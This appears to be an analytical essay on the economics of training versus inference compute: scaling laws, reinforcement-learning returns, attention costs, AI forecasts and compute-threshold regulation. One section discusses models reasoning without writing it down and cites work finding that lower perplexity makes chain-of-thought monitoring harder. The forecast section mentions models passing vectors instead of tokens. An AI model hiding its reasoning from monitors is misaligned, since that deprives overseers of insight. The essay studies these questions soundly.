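A later estimate uses the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compares how many tokens models need to score 70%. One group of models needed 111,300 tokens, and a group with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. (MIRI gives the increase as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times, but its token counts don't support that.)

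The increase in compute is probably smaller than the increase in tokens. If developers scale model size and data together, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third as many weights, so each token takes about a third of the compute. Ignoring attention, 14 times as many tokens would take about 4.5 times as much compute.

### A small model against one 14 times larger

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested trading training compute for inference compute on 500 competition mathematics problems. They fine-tuned a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to revise its own answers. In a second set-up, the model searched among partial solutions using a verifier that scored each step. They compared the smaller model with one that had about 14 times as many weights and gave a single answer to each problem.

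To make the comparison fair, they gave both models the same total compute. Training a model with *N* weights on $D_p$ tokens takes about $6ND_p$ operations, and generating $D_i$ tokens takes about $2ND_i$. A model with *M* times as many weights multiplies both by *M*. If the developer keeps the small model and spends the difference on inference, its inference compute can grow by a factor of

$$k=M+3\,\frac{D_p}{D_i}\,(M-1)$$

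The fewer tokens a model generates over its lifetime, the more the small model can spend on each answer. With *M* = 14, the three cases that Snell and colleagues tested work out as follows:

| Tokens generated per training token | Inference the small model can afford |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258× |
| 0.79 | 63× |
| 22 | 16× |

The small model generally did better on easy and medium problems, especially when it had the most inference compute. The larger model often did better on the hardest two fifths of the problems and when the models were used heavily. Extra inference hardly helped on the very hardest problems.

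The comparison favours the small model in two ways. The larger model got no extra inference compute, which might have helped it too. Snell and colleagues also chose the best strategy for each difficulty level but didn't count the compute used to judge difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts per problem.

Difficulty here depends on how often the small model solved the problem, so the result is close to what we'd expect from repeated sampling. If a model never produces a correct solution, a verifier can't find one.

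### Why heavy use favours smaller models

For a model that answers *Q* queries with *T* tokens each, the total compute is roughly

$$C=6ND+2N\,QT$$

where *D* is the number of training tokens. A developer can lower the second term with a smaller model and make up for its size by training it on more data. How much more depends on the scaling law. In the fit from the Olmo Hybrid study, the parts of the error that depend on model size and on data both shrink with an exponent of 0.22. At the point that minimises training compute, these two parts are equal. Halving the model multiplies the first part by $2^{0.22}$, or 1.16, so the second has to fall to 0.84 of its old value. This takes

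$$0.84^{-1/0.22}\approx2.3$$

times as much data, before rounding. Since the model is half the size, training compute rises by only 13%.

Suppose a model with 200 billion weights and 4 trillion training tokens is at this point, and each answer takes 10,000 tokens. The table shows the total compute, in units of $10^{24}$ operations, for four models with the same prediction error.

| Weights | Training tokens | Training only | 100 million queries | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
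|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 4 trillion | 4.8 | **5.2** | 8.8 | 45 | 405 |
| 100 billion | 9 trillion | 5.4 | 5.6 | **7.4** | 25 | 205 |
| 50 billion | 30 trillion | 8.9 | 9.0 | 9.9 | **19** | 109 |
| 25 billion | 207 trillion | 31 | 31 | 31 | 36 | **81** |

The 100-billion-weight model becomes the better choice after about 320 million queries, and the 50-billion-weight model after about 3.5 billion queries. The smallest model needs so much data that finding enough text might be harder than paying for the compute.

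Longer answers have the same effect as more queries. If a reasoning model writes 100,000 tokens per answer instead of 10,000, it reaches each of these points after a tenth as many queries. Meta has moved in this direction, training Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, far more than would minimise training compute.

Training compute also becomes more valuable the more a model is used, because every copy benefits from it. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* gives an example in which training a model and running it each take $10^{26}$ operations. Running twice as many copies doubles the output, and so does doubling the training compute. If the two effects multiply, a developer who does both gets four times the output for twice the compute. Epoch AI notes that trading training compute for inference compute works only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, before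 returns diminish.

### Reinforcement learning as a third option

Developers can also put more compute into reinforcement learning. Like the rest of training, it is done only once, but much of the compute goes to generating attempts. Reinforcement learning also gives the model little feedback for the compute it uses. A solution of 10,000 tokens may receive a single reward for its final answer, whereas in pretraining every token provides a correction.

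Toby Ord estimated the returns from OpenAI's published charts. In *How well does RL scale*, he reads the o1 chart as showing that 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the AIME from about 33% to 66%. On a later chart, which covers o1 and o3, accuracy on another version of the AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as this training grew 10,000-fold. Both charts give about 16 points for each tenfold increase. Inference gives about 30 points, by the rule of thumb described earlier. Rounding the ratio to two, we can write

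$$\text{accuracy}=a+30\log_{10}I+15\log_{10}R$$

where *I* is the compute per answer and *R* the compute for reinforcement learning. Matching a 10-fold rise in *I* then takes a 100-fold rise in *R*, and matching a 100-fold rise takes a 10,000-fold one.

At first, improving a model through reinforcement learning can still take less compute. Suppose the model with 100 billion weights used $10^{22}$ operations for reinforcement learning and answers a billion queries. The table shows the total compute for each option, again in units of $10^{24}$ operations.

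| Accuracy gained | By reinforcement learning alone | By inference alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 2 |
| 30 points | 1 | 20 |
| 60 points | 100 | 200 |
| 90 points | 10,000 | 2,000 |

Reinforcement learning gains the first 30 points with far less compute than inference does, because so little compute went into it before. By the third step, inference takes less. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord argues that companies have had large gains because they started from such a low base, and that further increases this large will soon be impractical. Most later gains from this kind of training would then require more reasoning tokens, which make every answer more expensive.

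The ScaleRL study, which Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues published in October 2025, suggests that the exchange rate isn't fixed. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning experiments and found that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here $R_0$ is the accuracy at the start, $A$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute needed for half the possible gain, and $B$ the steepness. The researchers used the early part of a run to predict the rest, up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Some changes to the training recipe raised the ceiling, while others mainly made learning more efficient.

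If accuracy starts near zero and the ceiling is 100%, going from 20% to 80% takes $16^{1/B}$ times as much compute, where $B$ is the steepness of the curve. Ord's factor of 10,000 corresponds to a steepness of 0.3, but with a steepness of 1 the factor would be only 16. With a ceiling of 75%, no amount of compute would reach 80%. Ord's estimate may therefore describe OpenAI's recipe in 2024 and early 2025 better than it describes reinforcement learning in general, and companies have a strong incentive to find more efficient recipes.

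Fitting S-curves to Ord's figures gives a steepness of 0.30 to 0.33 for reinforcement learning and 0.60 for inference, so the ratio is still about two. A more serious problem is that all these figures come from one company and one mathematics contest. The effects of reinforcement learning and inference are also hard to separate, because models often write longer solutions as this training continues, as R1-Zero did. Part of the gain that Ord attributes to the training may therefore come from extra inference.

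### Inference output as training data

A developer can also use inference to produce better training data. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a verifier picks out the correct ones, and the developer trains the model on them. Snell and colleagues expected this to become a loop, in which each improved model produces better solutions for the next round of training.

Suppose a model with 100 billion weights has a 2% chance of solving each of a million programming problems in one attempt. Making 100 attempts at each problem, with 10,000 tokens per attempt, takes $2\times10^{23}$ operations and solves about 870,000 of the problems. Training on one correct solution to each solved problem takes only about $5\times10^{21}$ operations. If the model could then solve similar problems in one attempt instead of 100, it would save about $2\times10^{17}$ operations per problem. After about a million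 problems, the savings would equal the compute used to generate the solutions and train on them.

Real models won't improve this much from one round, but the example shows why using a lot of inference compute in the laboratory can reduce how much users need. Developers can also train a smaller model on a large model's output, as DeepSeek did when it trained its Qwen-based models on R1's solutions.

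*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes inference that improves answers for outside users from inference used in training. Only the first makes each answer more expensive.

The loop depends on reliable checking. In the earlier example of a verifier that wrongly accepted 5% of bad attempts, only 27% of the accepted solutions were correct, so training on them would mostly teach the model mistakes. The loop also gives the model nothing to learn from on problems it never solves.

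### Reasoning without writing it down

Better pretraining can let a model directly answer some questions that a weaker model has to work through in writing. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that OpenAI models with lower prediction error after pretraining reason better without a chain of thought. Some changes to the architecture also help.

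OpenAI measures this prediction error as log-perplexity:

$$-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t)$$

where $p(x_t)$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Small differences can matter a lot. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scores 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token is 44% at the first score and 47% at the second.

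OpenAI's published figures suggest that pretraining is improving faster than before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluator METR, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 per year since. The test set is small, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

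In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that other training methods mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining creates. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar log-perplexity in the same data despite being released almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining and from reasoning.

Models' unwritten reasoning has since improved faster than some researchers expected. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete half the time without a chain of thought. The answer is most likely between 15 and 40 minutes, though this estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the test tasks. The same researchers had used data up to April 2026 to predict that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

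Pretraining may not be the only cause. Kahn (2026) reports in *Fortune* that part of Astra uses recurrent depth, which means running the same layers several times for each token. This uses more inference-time compute to carry out more steps in sequence, without adding weights or writing extra tokens that would lengthen the context.

Developers can't read reasoning that a model never writes, which is a drawback for safety. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity tend to be better at reasoning without writing it down, and concludes that lowering perplexity makes models harder to monitor.

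### How cheaper attention changes the exchange rate

Most of these estimates count only the operations needed to multiply by the weights. Under full attention, a chain of *T* tokens takes about

$$C=2NT\left(1+\frac{T}{2n^*}\right)$$

Here $n^*$ is the crossover position, where attention takes as much compute as the weights. It is about 8,900 tokens for MiniMax's test model. For that model, the table compares longer chains with a 10,000-token chain that uses the same kind of attention.

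| Length of chain | Compute with full attention | Compute with sparse attention |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1× | 1× |
| 45,000 | 10× | 5× |
| 90,000 | 35× | 10× |
| 140,000 | 79× | 17× |

With ten times the inference compute needed for a 10,000-token chain, the model can write a chain of about 45,000 tokens with full attention or 90,000 with sparse attention. MIRI's figures suggest that generating about 14 times as many tokens can replace a tenfold increase in training compute. Putting all these tokens in one chain raises inference compute 79-fold with full attention and 17-fold with sparse attention. If the model instead makes 14 separate attempts of 10,000 tokens each, inference compute rises 14-fold with either kind of attention.

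These figures count only operations, not memory traffic. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (2025) criticises research on inference scaling for generally optimising compute instead of whole-system performance. Sparse attention reduces memory traffic less than it reduces arithmetic, so it may lower the price of an answer by less than the table suggests.

Reducing the compute used by attention also strengthens the case for training small models for longer. The total-compute example assumed that halving the number of weights halves the compute per token. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* makes the same assumption, but only for short contexts. The assumption fails for long answers under full attention, as with the Qwen3 models, but holds much better when attention takes little compute.

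Sparse attention saves compute mostly on long texts, and much of pretraining uses short ones. It therefore reduces the compute needed for long reasoning, and for the reinforcement learning that teaches models to do it, relative to the compute needed for pretraining.

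## What earlier forecasts assumed and what the trends show now

The best-known AI forecasts relied on training compute, which in 2020 accounted for most of what went into a model. Long contexts and inference-time compute have since made training compute a less informative measure.

### The scaling laws

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues fitted three formulas for prediction error *L*:

$$L(N)=\left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076},\quad L(D)=\left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095},\quad L(C)=\left(\frac{2.7\times10^{28}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

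The first applies when only the number of weights *N* limits performance, and the second when only the number of training tokens *D* does. The third applies when a developer splits the training compute *C*, measured in operations, optimally between weights and tokens. Ten times as much compute multiplies the error by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89. The improvement is slow, but Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it levelling off.

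Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most additional compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that size and data should each grow by about 3.2 times. Part of the difference arose because Kaplan and colleagues had not adjusted the training schedule to the length of each run. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes much of the rest to the way they counted model size, which left out the vocabulary tables that hold a large share of a small model's weights.

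Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula

$$L(N,D)=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

and tested their advice with a model called Chinchilla. It was a quarter the size of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but trained on almost five times as much data.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Operations | Error from size | Error from data | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
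| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

The errors in the table are calculated from the formula. Chinchilla also did better than Gopher in practice on a wide range of tasks, with similar training compute and much less compute for inference.

The exact constants are less certain than they look. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which tried to replicate the fit, estimated exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula fits the original data well but predicts larger models less accurately the further it extrapolates. This matters for forecasts of AI progress, which often extrapolate by several orders of magnitude.

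### What the usual estimate of compute leaves out

Both groups estimated training compute as $C=6ND$, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the sum of two operations per weight and token for the prediction and about four more to adjust the weights. This estimate leaves out the part of attention compute that grows with context length. Hoffmann and colleagues compared it with a full count that included this part, and the two differed by at most 10% for six models with up to 6.8 billion weights.

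That agreement depends on short texts. If every training text has *n* tokens and the model uses full attention, the compute is

$$C=6ND\left(1+\frac{n}{2n^*}\right)$$

where $n^*$ is the crossover position from the first section, at which attention takes as much compute as the weights. The table shows the factor in brackets for the standard model of width 8,192 and for MiniMax's test model. The last column uses the savings from sparse attention given earlier.

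| Tokens per training text | Standard model, full attention | MiniMax's model, full attention | MiniMax's model, sparse attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1.04 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 32,768 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 131,072 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 1.5 |
| 1,048,576 | 12 | 60 | 3.1 |

For a whole training run, the error is usually much smaller than in the bottom rows, because developers do most pretraining on short texts. If MiniMax's model trained on 30 trillion tokens in texts of 4,096 tokens and then on 1 trillion in texts of 131,072, the true total would be 46% higher than $6ND$ with full attention and 24% higher with sparse attention. Switching to sparse attention would thus save about 15% of the run's compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models was growing four- to fivefold per year. At that rate, the saving equals about six weeks of growth.

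### What each forecast took as its driver

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train a model with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Most of her estimates started from the human brain, which she put at about $10^{15}$ operations per second, and assumed that the model would need about ten times as many. She then multiplied three numbers:

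$$C=\text{operations per second}\times\text{seconds per training example}\times\text{number of examples}$$

Some anchors took the number of training examples from scaling laws. Others used the computation that a brain performs during a childhood, or the roughly $10^{41}$ operations that all animal brains performed during evolution. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was around 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040.

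Her method set the model's size by comparison with the brain and treated inference as the compute needed to run a model of that size. It had no term for context length, and it didn't allow running the model for longer to make up for less training. Long tasks mattered only because they might require longer training examples. If each example took 1,000 times as long, training took 1,000 times as much compute.

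In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that physical training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude per year. Together, they multiplied effective compute by about $10^{0.5+0.5} = 10$ each year. He separately counted improvements such as chain of thought, tools and longer contexts as "unhobbling", which means letting a model use abilities it already has.

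Aschenbrenner foresaw much of the value of inference-time compute. Models at the time could think coherently for hundreds of tokens, and he expected that using millions would help as much as a large increase in training compute. But his tally of orders of magnitude didn't include the compute that attention needs over such a long text.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, relied more on the trend in time horizons and on AI speeding up AI research. In the scenario, inference compute mainly determines how many copies of a model a company can run and how fast they work. By March 2027, the fictional company runs 200,000 copies of its best coding model. The scenario also assumes two breakthroughs relevant to the limits described in earlier sections. One lets a model pass itself vectors, which hold far more information than written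 tokens. The other repeatedly uses large amounts of inference compute to produce training data for a better model.

The group has since moved its dates both earlier and later. The dates below are for two milestones. The first is an automated coder, an AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which would likewise replace all human researchers.

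| Forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026, Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026, Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026, Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026, all the authors | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) list several causes of the April change. Time horizons were growing faster than they had thought, and Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one. He could not have got this second revision from a trend line, because it was a judgement about what a time-horizon measurement means.

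In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described the weaknesses of their own method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Their model had used time horizons to set the effective compute that an automated coder needs, but nobody knows which horizon corresponds to such a coder. People also disagree on whether the horizon should grow faster than exponentially as effective compute increases. They therefore added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up those companies' engineers. When time horizons set the requirement, the model still has no separate terms for attention or reasoning length. If more efficient attention lets an agent finish longer tasks, the model counts this as a gain from effective compute.

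The main cause of the November revision was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it guessed AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. They calculate that this puts Anthropic five months ahead of the original scenario.

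Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, and it relies heavily on one assessment whose evidence is mostly secret. METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

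### Does new attention change the slope or the constant?

An improvement can help by the same factor at every scale, which changes the constant in a scaling law, or by a factor that grows with scale, which changes the slope. The difference is large for a forecast that covers many orders of magnitude. Suppose the reducible part of the error falls as $C^{-\gamma}$, and a new design raises the exponent to $\gamma'$. If the two designs are equally good at a compute of $C_0$, the old design needs

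$$\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{\gamma'/\gamma-1}$$

times as much compute to match the new one at *C*. With an exponent 10% larger and $C_0=10^{21}$, the new design is 2.5 times as efficient at $10^{25}$ operations and 4 times as efficient at $10^{27}$. A change in the constant that is worth a factor of 2.5 stays at 2.5.

Most evidence suggests that new kinds of attention change the constant in the scaling law rather than the exponent. In the Olmo Hybrid study, the exponents for transformers and hybrids were too similar to tell apart. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) compared three linear designs with a transformer, in models with up to 7 billion weights, and found that they scale similarly. Neither study tested models as large as today's leading ones, and an exponent 10% larger would be easy to miss in a fit over a few orders of magnitude.

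The switch from LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, to transformers is a precedent for a change in slope. In a 2025 study, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Using published work, they estimated that other innovations added less than another tenfold. They then compared models of increasing size and found that transformers have a larger scaling exponent than LSTMs. Extrapolating this difference to the largest models of 2023 raised the total gain they could explain to about 6,900-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers.

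So self-attention probably did change the slope, while most other innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested did not. A figure for algorithmic progress therefore applies only at a particular scale. Someone training a small model has gained much less from the past decade's research than a company training the largest models.

According to Moonshot's announcement of *Kimi K3*, this very large model has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2, released a year earlier. Moonshot credits the gain to Kimi Delta Attention, to a new way of passing information between layers, to more selective use of experts, and to better training and data, but doesn't say how much each contributed. In Moonshot's earlier tests on smaller models, its linear hybrid was about 1.16 times as efficient to train as a model with latent attention throughout. If that held for K3, the remaining changes would account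 for a factor of about 2.2.

A gain of 2.5 times in a year is also close to the earlier trend. It means the compute needed for a given result halves about every nine months, and Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it had been halving about every eight. At least by Moonshot's figure, replacing most of the full attention in a model with 2.8 trillion weights left algorithmic progress near its usual pace.

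These figures describe training. During inference, more efficient attention saves more as contexts get longer. If developers lengthen contexts whenever they train a larger model, a graph of inference cost against scale would therefore appear to change slope, even if the scaling law's exponent stayed the same.

### Time horizons

METR measures how difficult a task is by how long it takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it runs each agent six times per task and fits a curve that relates success to task length. We can write the curve as

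$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b}$$

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* the time horizon and *b* the steepness. At *t* = *h* the chance of success is 50%. With *b* = 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 7 hours.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models have now reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 it was about an hour. For comparison, METR (2026) published these earlier fits in January:

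| Tasks and period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Original tasks, since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6× |
| Revised tasks, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Original tasks, since 2024 | 109 days | 10× |
| Revised tasks, since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |
| November 2026 update | about 110 days | 10× |

The horizon has clearly grown faster since 2024 than before. How much faster depends on the tasks, since changing about a third of them shortened the doubling time from 109 to 89 days. The November figure therefore doesn't show a second acceleration during 2026, but it doesn't show a slowdown yet either. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute and its compute could no longer grow as quickly as it had from a small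 base.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how hard the graph is to use. In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (confidence interval 5 to 66 hours). The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original prediction, although it comes from different tasks.

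Time horizons are shorter on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October, the share of research tasks its agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If we treat these as three-hour and six-hour tasks and apply METR's curve, the 50% horizon rose from about 54 minutes to about 2 hours 20 minutes. This horizon doubled every five months and was roughly a tenth as long as METR's.

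Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and calculates that extrapolations of METR's results are 33 and 41 times too high. He also argues that this 80% horizon is growing much more slowly than forecast. The curve we fitted to OpenAI's figures also shows slow growth, from about 13 minutes in March to 17 in October. OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks but remained unreliable at short ones, so their 50% horizon grew much more over those seven months than their 80% horizon.

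Some of the gap between benchmarks and real work comes from what each one measures. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast. METR's tasks are also well specified and have results that a program can check, and reinforcement learning and repeated sampling work best on such tasks. OpenAI's researchers may have given their agents different tasks as the models improved.

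### The capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score, giving more weight to success on harder ones. In a late 2025 analysis, Epoch AI found that the best models' scores had risen by about 8 points per year until around April 2024 and by about 15 points per year since. It noted that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning.

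OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, five months after the estimated break, but with so few leading models per year, the break's date is uncertain by several months. More recent figures are similar. The Russian news site iXBT (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points per year since August 2025, compared with 14 points per year since late 2024 in Epoch AI's version.

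Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 8 points per year, the horizon would double every 7.5 months, and at 14 to 16.4 points per year, every 3.7 to 4.3 months. These doubling times match METR's older and newer trends quite well. However, the two measures overlap in models and skills, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than if they were independent.

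### What each task costs

Neither the time horizon nor the capability index accounts for cost. MIRI's analysis finds that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis index falls by a median factor of 73 per year. The estimate varies greatly with the method, and a weighted average that excludes the lowest score threshold gives a factor of 27.

Spending is rising anyway, because people give AI more and harder work. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents per day in October, 62% more than in September. The top tenth of researchers by usage each used at least $23,000 worth per day, about twice as much as in September. These figures are per researcher, not per task, and many researchers run several agents at once.

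Ord has asked whether the costs of AI agents are rising exponentially along with their time horizons. If they are, part of the progress on METR's graph comes from spending more on each task, and agents may not be able to do their longest tasks economically. He argues that agents should be compared by their cost per hour of human work replaced, and sees signs that this cost has been rising for the most capable models, though the data are sparse.

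If an agent costs $10 per hour of human work it replaces, one attempt at a 27-hour task costs $270. If the horizon grows tenfold in a year at the same hourly rate, an attempt at the new horizon costs $2,700, but the cost of having a human do the task also grows tenfold. The agent loses its cost advantage only if its hourly rate rises. Retrying failed tasks also raises that rate, and often doesn't help. METR found that GPT-5, on tasks near its time horizon, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

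If an agent with full attention keeps its whole history in context and works ten times as long, the part of its hourly rate that pays for attention rises tenfold. That part stays roughly constant if the agent uses a fixed-size memory or regularly summarizes its history. More efficient attention could therefore have contributed to the rise in time horizons by making long runs affordable.

### Why these trends can't isolate attention or inference

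To measure what attention contributed, we would need two versions of a leading model that differ only in their attention, tested on long tasks with the same budget. Nobody has published such a comparison. The models that set the trends come mostly from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which don't publish their attention designs. Each new model differs from the last in its size, data, reinforcement learning and agent software as well.

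Capability indexes would also miss some of the effect. When DeepSeek converted V3.1-Terminus to sparse attention, long contexts took less compute to process, but standard benchmark scores barely changed, so an index based on them would show almost no progress. If developers then use the saved compute for longer reasoning, the scores rise, and the index can't distinguish this gain from one due to better training.

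Inference is easier to vary, because users can set a model's reasoning effort. MIRI's analysis compares two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one had nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from each additional token as the smaller model did, but on a customer-service test the smaller model gained more. How much progress comes from inference therefore depends on both the task and the training. METR sets a token limit for every run of its tests and checks that each model had enough tokens. The results are therefore a fair measure of what a model can do, but they don't show how much of a longer time horizon comes from generating more tokens.

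The acceleration at Anthropic is hard to explain for similar reasons. METR found that Anthropic's internal capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the speedup to AI's help with research. Naam points out that some of the gain came from Anthropic catching up with competitors, and that economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

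### Rules based on training compute

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The provider must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. MIRI has proposed banning training runs above $10^{24}$ operations as part of an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence.

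A regulator can apply such a threshold before anyone knows what a model can do, because developers have to plan their training compute in advance. The threshold also spares small developers, who can't afford to reach it. The main empirical argument for keeping it is that training compute still limits what inference can achieve. In MIRI's analysis, Fernando Ruiloba Portilla finds that models with more training compute score higher at any token budget, and that gains from additional tokens level off in every period he examined. He concludes that a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations is unlikely to match one trained with $10^{27}$ just by reasoning for longer.

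But the gains now last longer before they level off, and the benchmarks he used are mostly short exam questions. Agents that work for days can use far more tokens productively. A rule that ignores inference also treats a model that answers in seconds the same as one that a company runs as thousands of cooperating agents.

Ord also objects that inference can produce training data, so a developer could use the loop described earlier to keep improving a model without crossing the threshold. The EU's rule partly covers this, because the Act's preamble counts computation for generating synthetic data as training compute. MIRI's proposal has a separate limit of $10^{23}$ operations for training after pretraining. Ruiloba Portilla can't tell from public data whether companies run such a loop, but he notes that cheap inference and small, heavily trained models have created the conditions for it.

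More efficient training weakens a fixed threshold even if nobody uses extra inference. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, matching a model that took $10^{25}$ operations to train in 2024 takes about $4\times10^{23}$ three years later. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that developers working at small scale benefit less, which is a point in the threshold's favor. The Act also lets the European Commission adjust the threshold and designate models that fall below it.

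Changes to attention matter mainly for models close to the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations. One example is a model of the same shape as before, trained on the earlier mix of 30 trillion tokens in short texts and 1 trillion in long ones, with a $6ND$ estimate of $7.5\times10^{24}$. A full count gives $1.09\times10^{25}$ operations with full attention and $0.93\times10^{25}$ with sparse attention. The developer could therefore fall below the threshold by switching to sparse attention, with almost no change in what the model can do. A lower threshold would not remove this problem, but fewer of the most capable models would be close enough to the threshold to be affected.
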